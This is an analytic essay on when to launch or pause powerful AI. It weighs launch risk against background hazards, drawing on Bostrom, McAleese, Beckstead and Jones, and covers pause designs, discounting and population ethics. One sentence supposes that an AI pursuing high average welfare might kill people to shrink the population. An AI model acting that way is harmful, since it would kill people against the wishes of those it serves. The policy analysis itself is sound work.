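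If AI accelerates research, its effect on risk depends partly on which research it accelerates. A reader in the same forum discussion raises two reasons to expect safety to fall behind, both of which favour slower growth. Wei Dai argues that safe artificial general intelligence is harder to build than an unsafe version and receives less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on an unsafe system is easier to divide among many people working at once and benefits more from extra computing power.

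Another participant replies that the effort people devote to safety matters more than the time they have. A richer society might achieve more in less time than a poor and reckless one that wastes the extra years.

Even if AI speeds up safety research less than capability research, the dangerous gap between them doesn't necessarily widen. As an invented example, suppose a capability takes 10 years to develop, and the work needed to make it safe takes either 12 or 30 years. The gap is then 2 years (2 percent) or 20 years (18 percent), where the figures in brackets are the approximate chance of catastrophe during the gap if the hazard is 1 percent a year.

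| Time needed for safety | Gap without AI's help | Gap if AI makes both five times as fast | Gap if capability is five times as fast and safety twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 2 years (2.0%) | 0.4 years (0.4%) | 4 years (3.9%) |
| 30 years | 20 years (18.1%) | 4 years (3.9%) | 13 years (12.2%) |

The gap narrows whenever AI saves more years of safety research than of capability research. In the last column, AI saves eight years of capability research. It saves six years of safety research in the first row, so the gap widens, and 15 years in the second, so the gap narrows. Comparing the speedups isn't enough, because the years saved also depend on how much work remains.

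The economic models discussed here can't settle which case applies to AI, because none of them measures how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the incentives of competing developers, as does Currie, and *The Economics of p(doom)* considers how much safety spending the risk would justify. Figures for AI's effect on research as a whole wouldn't settle it either, since they could rise even if safety work hardly benefited. A useful test would compare the time AI saves on safety and capability projects of similar difficulty, then estimate how much of each kind of work is left.

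The table also assumes that developers release a system as soon as they can build it. They could instead wait for the safety work to finish, and researchers use models of launch dates to study when waiting is worthwhile.

Some protective work may not speed up at all. Legislatures take time to pass laws, and some faults appear only after years of use. Suppose four of the 12 years of safety work in the first row could not be sped up. Even if AI did the other eight years of work instantly, safety would take four years and the capability two, leaving the same two-year gap as without AI's help.

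## How long is it worth delaying a dangerous AI to make it safer?

Developers who could launch a powerful AI system today can keep working on its safety instead. Waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but in the meantime the world still faces other dangers that a successful launch might have removed. Another year of delay lowers the total chance of catastrophe only if it reduces the risk from the launch by more than the risk those other dangers add during that year.

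### When to stop waiting

Let p be the probability that a launch causes catastrophe, which falls as safety work continues. The background hazard, h, covers everything else that could end civilisation before the launch. Assume that a successful launch ends the danger for good. The world then reaches a secure future only if it survives the wait and the launch goes well:

P(secure future) = e^(−h·t) × (1 − p(t))

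The best launch date is where the derivative of this product is zero:

−dp/dt − h·(1 − p) = 0, so (−dp/dt) / (1 − p) = h

Developers should wait until the yearly fall in p, divided by 1 − p, drops to the level of the background hazard. The rule divides by 1 − p because a background catastrophe prevents a secure future only if the launch would have succeeded.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits a rule of this kind to a 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the ongoing background risk before launch against the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence. Under this rule, the best time to launch is when the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − p, is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard.

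As an invented example, suppose p starts at 20 percent and falls at a proportional rate of 5 percent a year, while the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The first year of delay removes about 0.98 percentage points of launch risk and adds about 0.08 points of background risk. The gain from waiting shrinks as p falls, and the best launch date is about 46 years from the start.

| Delay | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a secure future |
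|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 2 years | 18.1% | 99.8% | 81.7% |
| 10 years | 12.1% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| 20 years | 7.4% | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| 46 years | 2.0% | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 90.5% | 90.4% |

The first 20 years of delay add almost 11 percentage points to the chance of a secure future, and the next 26 add less than 3. Missing the best date by a decade or two therefore makes little difference.

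If safety work reduces p at a constant proportional rate, now written r, the yearly fall is r·p. Developers should then launch once p is no higher than a threshold:

p* = h / (h + r)

In the example, the threshold is 0.001/0.051, or about 2 percent. The best delay depends heavily on the background hazard. It is 92 years when the hazard is 0.01 percent a year and less than four years when it is 1 percent. Above 1.25 percent, developers should launch at once.

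If p, the probability that launching the AI causes catastrophe, never falls, waiting gains nothing. Launching immediately is then best even when p is 99 percent, because a constant background hazard would eventually destroy the world anyway, and a 1 percent chance of safety is better than none. If there is no background hazard and p keeps falling, every further year of waiting helps, so there is no best launch date.

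Actors applying the same rule can also reach different decisions. A government that thought it had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by an enemy would launch once p fell below 16.7 percent, instead of waiting for 2 percent. If several governments or companies could launch, the least patient one would choose the date for everyone.

### How much other danger does a delay add?

Two earlier calculations compare AI with other causes of extinction and reach opposite results, mainly because they start from different guesses.

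In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence created that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He estimates that each extra year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take 50 years to solve. For the risk from other causes during a delay, he uses Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which total about 0.003 percent a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

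Under the launch rule, developers in this model should wait the full 50 years. Each year of waiting lowers p by one percentage point until it reaches zero, and that reduction is far larger than the background hazard. McAleese thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk if state risks were the only other danger.

He thinks the step risks of other technologies, such as engineered viruses, are a stronger argument for speed. Ord's estimates of these risks come to about 8 percent over the century. If an aligned superintelligence arrived first, it might help humanity develop those technologies safely, so the world would face one dangerous step instead of several.

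Suppose the other technologies will arrive soon, carry a total risk of 8 percent and become harmless if an aligned superintelligence already exists. Launching AI before they arrive gives a 1 − p chance of a secure future. Waiting until AI is perfectly safe gives a 92 percent chance, because the world must first survive the other technologies. Launching first is better only if p is already below 8 percent, far below McAleese's 50 percent. This agrees with his general conclusion that delay tends to reduce total risk when AI risk is high compared with the other risks.

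McAleese would prefer to change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies. He also warns that a delay could create a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap and powerful computers that would let many more groups build a superintelligence once they knew how. Poorer groups might have no safety team, and more competitors would find it harder to agree on precautions. In the launch rule, p could therefore rise during a wait.

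In a post on differential technological development for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Beckstead estimated how much extinction risk from other sources the world would avoid if AI arrived safely one year sooner. He used a survey of people who attended a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 gives about 0.164 points a year.

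Beckstead supposed that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Each year sooner that AI arrives would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk. In this example, speeding up reduces other extinction risks by slightly more than that, so the total risk falls.

| | Launch risk at the start | Removed by a year's delay | Added by a year's delay |
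|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% | 0.98 points | 0.08 points |
| McAleese, state risks only | 50% | 1 point | 0.003 points |
| Open Philanthropy | 5% | 0.125 points | 0.164 points |

Beckstead's result is sensitive to how quickly the risk falls. If halving the risk took 15 years instead of 20, the yearly gain from delay would be 0.167 points, almost equal to the yearly loss. The result also depends on when the risk falls within the 20 years. If it fell by the same proportion each year, the first year would remove about 0.17 points, and the launch rule would give a delay of just under three years.

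Open Philanthropy lists these limitations and has little confidence in the survey's figures. The post also points out that risks from new technologies won't be spread evenly over a century. If a dangerous form of manufacturing were due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2049 would do nothing to reduce the danger from manufacturing, because the AI would already have arrived in time.

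### Counting people who would die anyway

Existing people face a much higher background hazard than civilisation does. If the average person can expect to live another 40 years, their yearly death rate is about 2.5 percent, or 25 times the extinction hazard in the example. Putting 2.5 percent into the launch rule raises the threshold from 2 to 33 percent. Since p is only 20 percent, people who cared only about living to see a successful launch would want to launch immediately. A year's delay would remove 0.98 points of launch risk, but ordinary deaths would lower their chance of seeing a successful launch by about 2 points.

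Bostrom builds his paper on this comparison. He analyses the timing of superintelligence for people already alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may gain from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die of the disease first. He rejects the analogy with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe.

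His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, medicine would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

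(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds when p is below about 97.1 percent. The result depends on the enormous extension of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent figure doesn't mean people should accept such a risk when they could wait for a lower one. Suppose the launch risk is 95 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 70 years, which is better than 40. Launching after 15.5 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, gives 787 years.

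### Bostrom's waiting times

To find the best date, Bostrom adds the years people live before the launch to the years they can expect afterwards. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. With risk falling at rate r, his formula is equivalent to launching once p reaches

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This threshold is nearly the same as the earlier one, with an individual's death rate in place of the extinction hazard. Subtracting m₁ accounts for the value of the years lived while waiting, which makes people slightly more patient. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and r at 5 percent, the subtraction lowers the threshold from 33.3 percent to 32.4 percent.

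The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first column shows how much safety work reduces the launch risk each year, as a proportion of its current level.

| Yearly reduction in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
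| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One figure differs from the paper's. For an initial risk of 95 percent and a yearly reduction of 1 percent, the published table repeats the 14.3 years from the neighbouring column, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years.

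Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 1 percent a year, launching is better than waiting at any risk below a threshold of 69 percent. The risk is already below that, and waiting would reduce it too slowly to justify the deaths during the delay. If the yearly cut is 90 percent, the threshold is only 1 percent, but safety work reaches it in 1.7 years. The wait is longest at rates between these extremes. A cut of 10 percent a year gives a threshold of about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years to reach.

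The best delay can also change a lot depending on how people value the years they gain. With an initial risk of 50 percent and a 1 percent yearly reduction, the best delay in the basic model is zero. If people discount later years at 3 percent a year, it becomes 29.1 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for much less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay goes back to zero. If people also value each additional year less as their lives get longer, it becomes 4.4 years.

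With all three adjustments, the risk at the best launch date is often still high. Bostrom finds that if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, people should launch when it has fallen to 20.6 percent. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should wait until it is about 4 percent.

### Why a late pause might achieve more

Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, so Bostrom separates the time before such a system exists from any pause between completing it and using it widely. Before completion, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know exactly which design will matter. Afterwards, they can test the system itself and use its abilities in their safety work. He expects this to improve safety rapidly at first, then more slowly.

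The table shows the rates he assumes in one group of scenarios, with the total reductions they imply.

| Stage after the system exists | Yearly reduction in launch risk | Total reduction during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Next year | 25% | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% | 23% |
| After that | 2% | No limit |

The first two stages together cut the launch risk by 48 percent in about 16 months. In the same scenarios, he assumes that work before completion cuts the risk by 5 percent a year, so 16 months of that work would cut it by less than 7 percent.

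This explains why a few pause lengths keep appearing in his results. A 3.6-month pause ends when the fastest progress does, and a 1.3-year pause ends when progress slows again. If the system is five years away, the best pause after completion is 9.4 months when today's launch risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years when it is 50 percent, and five years when it is 95 percent.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also shorten the time before completion, and summarises the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years, and today's launch risk is 20 or 50 percent. If the system could be completed immediately, the best plan would be to complete it now and then pause for 1.3 years.

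The case for hurrying depends partly on assuming a burst of safety progress. With an initial risk of 50 percent and steady progress of 10 percent a year, the best total wait is 8.4 years. Adding the burst shortens it to 4.1 years, if the system can arrive at any time. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect the burst but doesn't measure its size.

A late pause also requires someone to keep a finished, dangerous system under control. Bostrom's main scenarios seem to conflict with Gan's, in which a pause is much more dangerous just before the final level of capability than at the start. The two assume different things about danger during the pause. Bostrom's main scenarios leave the death rate unchanged, while Gan's late stage has a state risk of about 0.60 a month.

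The launch rule shows how safe the system must be while developers hold it. During Bostrom's fastest stage of safety work, with a launch risk of 20 percent, pausing lowers total risk only if the background hazard is below about 2.5 percent a month. If the launch risk is 50 percent, the limit is about 10 percent a month. At Gan's hazard of 0.60, waiting would add more risk than even the fastest safety work could remove. A late pause is therefore most useful if the system is dangerous to release but fairly safe to keep in a laboratory.

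Bostrom considers a milder version of this problem, in which near-superintelligent AI doubles the ordinary death rate, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce. If the system already exists and its launch risk is 20 percent, the doubled death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

Researchers could also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In one of Bostrom's models, they start out knowing only that its risk is one of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, each equally likely. They run a test whenever safety work has reduced the risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers can launch sooner after a series of passes and wait longer after failures.

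Testing can lengthen the pause and make the launch safer, or shorten the pause and make the launch riskier. In one scenario, it raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the time saved is worth more than the added danger. Both results depend on developers being willing to delay when a system fails.

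### How a pause could make things worse

The formulas assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom warns that, in practice, trying to pause could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Work might move to a less careful country or a secret programme. An exemption for national security might shift development from civilian companies to the military. If computing hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended.

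A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also make people refuse another when a dangerous system was ready. A temporary ban might become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide might require a government with frightening powers.

A small chance of such a failure can outweigh a modest benefit. In the invented example, the first year of delay raises the chance of a secure future by about 0.9 percentage points. If an attempted pause had a 9 percent chance of backfiring and adding ten points to the launch risk, the expected loss would cancel that gain. The same chance of failure would matter much less for a pause that cut the launch risk from 20 percent to 10.

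Bostrom compares three ways to pause. A leading developer could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry a greater risk of bureaucracy or military control. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad if countries enforced it well, but it would be the most likely of the three to become permanent.

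He also describes a more limited agreement between the United States and China. If their projects were at similar stages and about to produce dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and perhaps inspectors could check that the biggest computing centres were idle.

### Replies to Bostrom

Some readers took the 97 percent threshold as Bostrom's view of an acceptable risk. He replied that it is only the risk below which an immediate launch would increase life expectancy under the simplest model's assumptions. His paper also says that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

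A reader on LessWrong objected that the paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does calculate the effect of such medicine, but he models it as a separate possibility and doesn't assign it a probability in his main results. For example, if people became confident that 90 percent of age-related decline would disappear within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years, since most could expect to live that long.

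The omission could matter even if the medical advance were much smaller. Suppose launch risk starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it at a rate of 5 percent a year. The formula gives a wait of 8.7 years if remaining life expectancy is 40 years, and 19.5 years if it is 80.

In the basic model, each year of safety work brings the launch a year closer. Developers launch when the risk falls to a fixed threshold, so a recommended delay of three years today becomes two years next year, not another three. The delay would start again only if safety progress stopped or people changed the threshold.

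People might still keep putting off the launch for other reasons. Bostrom suggests they could give too much weight to immediate danger each time the launch date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps hesitating to enter cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and each new group might find its own reasons for delay.

The most basic disagreement is about whether to count only the interests of people now alive. In a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says this approach might form one part of a more complex moral view. Someone who also cares about future generations would give extinction more weight than the same number of separate deaths, and so would use a background hazard closer to 0.1 percent than to 2.5 percent.

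### Would an extra year or two be enough?

Under the launch rule, whether Dario Amodei's extra year or two of safety work would be worthwhile depends on how much safer that time would make AI. We can use the rule to calculate how large the improvement would need to be.

The table shows the proportion by which two extra years would have to cut the launch risk to make up for the danger during those years. The first row uses the extinction hazard from the example, and the second uses an individual's death rate. The third uses a hazard of 1 percent a month, the AI Futures Project's example cap.

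| Danger while waiting | Launch risk 5% | Launch risk 20% | Launch risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 2.5% a year | 97% | 21% | 5% |
| 1% a month | No cut is enough | No cut is enough | 27% |

Safety progress of 5 percent a year would cut the launch risk by 9.5 percent over two years. For someone mainly concerned with extinction, this easily justifies the delay in the first row. For someone counting only the survival of existing people, it justifies the delay when the launch risk is 50 percent but not when it is 20 percent. It never does in the third row, because a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to a 21 percent chance of catastrophe over two years. A company running systems at that limit would have to make them safer during the delay, as well as the one it planned to launch.

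Slowing capabilities also doesn't guarantee more safety work. If the company used the freed computing power to serve customers rather than to do safety research, as in one of Gan's two kinds of pause, the launch risk might not fall at all.

An extra year or two is also longer than the lead Bostrom thinks any developer has. If one company slows down and its rivals don't, a rival may launch first, and the world gains only the few months of the lead. If safety work reduces risk by 5 percent a year, three months of it would lower a 20 percent launch risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the company already had the finished system and safety progressed at Bostrom's fastest rate, the same three months would lower the risk by 5.2 points. The leading company might reasonably save its lead until its system is finished, while a coordinated slowdown could give everyone more time before then.

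### What nobody has measured

Only the ordinary death rate in these calculations comes from good data. McAleese calls his estimate of launch risk very uncertain, Beckstead took his from a survey, and Bostrom tries values from 1 to 99 percent. Nobody can measure this risk by observing repeated launches, because the first failure might be permanent. Tests of weaker systems can provide evidence, but researchers must still judge how well the results apply to stronger ones.

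The rate of safety progress is just as uncertain and can affect the best delay more. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and the extinction hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 79 years when safety progresses at 1 percent a year, 46 years at 5 percent, and 9 years at 50 percent. A list of solved technical problems wouldn't establish the rate, because the remaining problems could account for most of the risk.

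The models also assume that a successful launch removes all the background danger. If it removed only half, delay would add less risk, because the world would face the other half whenever the launch came. With an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting would add only 0.05 percent a year, and the best delay in the example would rise from 46 to 60 years.

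## How do discounting and the choice of whose welfare counts change the answer?

People who agree about every risk can still disagree about how fast AI should progress because they value the outcomes differently. If later benefits count for less, or if only people now alive count, a good outcome loses much of its value by coming late, which is a reason to hurry. But the loss from delay is almost nothing compared with the expected loss from even a small extra chance of catastrophe if everyone who might ever live counts equally.

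### A discount rate as an outside clock

At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−0.02t) of its full value, which is also the chance of surviving t years with a hazard of 2 percent a year. Discounting therefore changes expected value in the same way as adding an exit from every state to an ending worth nothing. In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a forum post extending an economic model by Charles Jones, Tom Houlden notes that a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as a 1 percent discount rate.

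Faster progress doesn't speed up this extra exit. In the example chain, suppose the secure future is worth 10 a year forever, instead of a lump sum W, and the discount rate is 2 percent. The discount rate adds to the exit rates in the denominators:

V(secure future) = 10/0.02 = 500

V(advanced AI) = (2 + 0.04 × 500) / (0.05 + 0.02) = 314.3

V(today) = (1 + 0.10 × 314.3) / (0.11 + 0.02) = 249.5

If all the chain's rates double, the 0.02 stays the same:

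V(advanced AI) = (2 + 0.08 × 500) / (0.10 + 0.02) = 350

V(today) = (1 + 0.20 × 350) / (0.22 + 0.02) = 295.8

Doubling the pace now adds about 46 units of value, although the chance of catastrophe is still 27.3 percent. The slower path was better when there was no discounting and the secure future was worth the same lump sum whenever it began.

The outside clock explains the reversal. If the clock rings at a rate of 2 percent a year, the original chain has a 44.0 percent chance of reaching the secure future before it rings. Doubling the chain's rates raises that chance to 55.6 percent. The discounted value of life before the secure future falls from 29.7 to 18.1, but the secure future's contribution rises from 219.8 to 277.8.

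The next table repeats the comparison at other discount rates. Its last column gives the largest one-off chance of catastrophe that would be worth accepting today in return for doubling the pace.

| Discount rate | Value at original speed | Value at double speed | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,110 | 7,191 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 592 | 653 | 9.3% |
| 2% | 249 | 296 | 15.7% |
| 5% | 69 | 93 | 25.8% |

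Discounting makes people willing to take more risk for speed because it gives less weight to the future that a catastrophe would destroy. But it favours speed only if life after the transition is good enough. At a 2 percent discount rate, doubling the pace of the chain is worthwhile only if the secure future is worth more than about 2 a year. If progress mainly adds years of life rather than improving them, discounting can favour waiting, as it did for some of Bostrom's launch dates.

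Houlden says the American and British governments use discount rates of roughly 2 to 4 percent, and suggests that people who give great weight to the long-term future might use less than 1 percent. Natural dangers are too small to justify the higher rates. If the risk really were 2 percent a year, we would have only a 14 percent chance of surviving a century, but the upper bound on natural risk cited earlier is about 0.0001 percent a year. Most of a 2 percent rate must therefore reflect something else, such as impatience. Ord thinks impatience is a poor reason to accept fewer good things in order to have them sooner.

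Population growth can offset discounting. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a planner who adds up everyone's welfare with one who cares about the average. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a 2 percent discount rate has the effect of a 1 percent rate for the first planner, who gives later years more weight because more people live in them. The effective rate for the second planner remains 2 percent.

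### The cost of delay when everyone counts

Total utilitarians try to maximize everyone's total welfare, including that of people who might never be born, so for them a delay could mean an enormous loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, each second's delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

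Although this seems to support developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion, because the chance that settlement happens at all matters much more than its date. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date by only years or decades.

To see the size of the difference, suppose a good future would last until a fixed date a billion years away, and a delay of d years would raise the chance of reaching it from 80 to 81 percent. The delay is worthwhile if

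0.81 × (1 billion − d) > 0.80 × 1 billion

which holds when d is below about 12.3 million years. Bostrom similarly says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concludes that utilitarians should try to minimise existential risk, even though delay has such a high cost. The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed its meaning. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people now usually mean the loss if expansion fails, where Bostrom meant the cost of delaying it.

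The figure of 10 million years assumes that the delay itself adds no danger and that future benefits keep their full weight. If either a discount rate or an outside hazard reduces the value of the future by a proportion r each year, the longest worthwhile delay is

d = ln(81/80) / r = 0.0124/r

This ignores the value of life during the delay, which would make waiting slightly more attractive.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Longest delay worth one percentage point of safety |
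|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6 months |
| 2% | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 12 years |
| One in 870,000 | 10,800 years |
| None, with a good future ending in a billion years | 12.3 million years |

Bostrom argues that his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but only an extremely low rate would justify a delay of millions of years. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year would cancel the whole benefit of a one-point improvement in about 12 years. The 10 million years is therefore better understood as a measure of how valuable safety is than as a practical recommendation to wait that long.

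In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say they think a democratic government can't use this kind of argument to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, because if the future is valuable enough, even a tiny reduction in existential risk would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The argument also depends on the good future lasting a long time, and Thorstad doubts it will if the danger continues for many centuries.

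### Counting only people who exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then bad because it harms people who are alive, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

Bostrom describes a version that counts people who exist now and people who will exist whichever policy is chosen. In practice, the second group adds very little, because a large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Almost nobody born in the distant future would exist under both policies. Bostrom mentions one exception, people already conceived but not yet born.

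If existing people have no prospect of benefiting from space settlement, extinction would shorten their lives by perhaps 40 years on average. Bostrom says this would be a huge disaster, but on roughly the same scale as poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be one important goal among several.

The balance changes if some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology. Bostrom argues that putting the chance of this below about 1 percent would be overconfident. He accepts that extra wealth adds little to the welfare of people who are already rich, but thinks much longer lives or greater mental abilities might add more. People who care only about those now alive would then have strong reasons both to avoid catastrophe and to hurry, because anyone who died while waiting would miss the benefits.

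The example chain shows how large the conflict could be. Suppose people now alive have a death rate of 2.5 percent a year from causes other than catastrophe. Each then has a 39.5 percent chance of reaching the secure future at the original speed and a 52.2 percent chance at double speed. Humanity's chance is 72.7 percent at either speed.

Someone who cared only about whether existing people reached the secure future would accept up to a 24 percent one-off risk of catastrophe to double the pace of AI progress. A total utilitarian who expected that future to last until a fixed date a billion years away would accept an extra risk of at most about one in 69 million, because starting it sooner would add only about 14.5 years to it.

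The main argument for person-affecting views is that someone who is never born isn't deprived of anything. A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had, and it can seem strange to ask billions of living people to make sacrifices so that more people will exist. These views also avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If only total welfare counts, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

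The main argument against person-affecting views concerns future people whose identities depend on what we do. Suppose a government buried waste that would poison everyone in a region 200 years later. If burying it had also changed who was born, the victims would not have existed otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, the government would have made no one worse off, provided the victims' lives were still worth living. Nor would a painless extinction be a loss on this view if it came after everyone now alive had died and nobody born in the meantime would have existed had we acted differently. Total utilitarianism counts both as losses because it adds up welfare regardless of whose it is.

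Caring about average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion, but Growiec and Prettner warn that a powerful AI system pursuing a high average could prefer a small population and might even kill people to achieve one.

Even if only existing people count, there is a strong case for safety spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that people's usual willingness to pay for safety implies that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. That is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified even with no weight on future generations.

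### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Even someone who counts everyone equally must decide how much people's lives would improve if they were wealthier. Jones asks how much existential risk society should accept in return for faster economic growth (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024).

In his first model, society uses an advanced AI system for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while the system runs, and the hazard is h. Jones simplifies the problem by letting all the growth and all the risk happen at once. Afterwards, any survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

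e^(−h·T) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(g·T)

Here c₀ is today's consumption per person, and u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the rule for when to stop:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about 250,000 dollars, or roughly six times yearly consumption of 40,000 dollars.

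If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, using it for one more year permanently raises consumption by about 10 percent. Suppose each future year of life is worth six years' consumption. With a 1 percent hazard, the expected loss is then equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should continue. With a 2 percent hazard, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop immediately. Jones invented both hazard rates to show how sensitive the decision is to them.

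How long to continue depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, with γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's value of life gives

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. As its value approached 7, people would gain less from further growth but would still be risking everything they already had.

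| γ | Best time to use AI if h is 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of catastrophe | Best time if h is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | None |

With logarithmic utility, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, society should stop after consumption has risen by 57 percent.

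The answer also depends on how much people consume initially. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. They would gain from using AI even at a 2 percent hazard, whereas the average American would not. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on growth.

### Why longer lives change the result

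In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI or never does, and all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for an average of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

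The table shows the largest acceptable one-off risk of extinction in each case. The row for 1.01 approximates logarithmic utility.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 percent risk, or one in 14. It would raise the value of a year from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would provide about half of that benefit anyway, so the acceptable risk is about half as large.

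Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones uses a discount rate of 1 percent after allowing for births, and deaths reduce the value of the future by another 1 percent a year. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more. That gain would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

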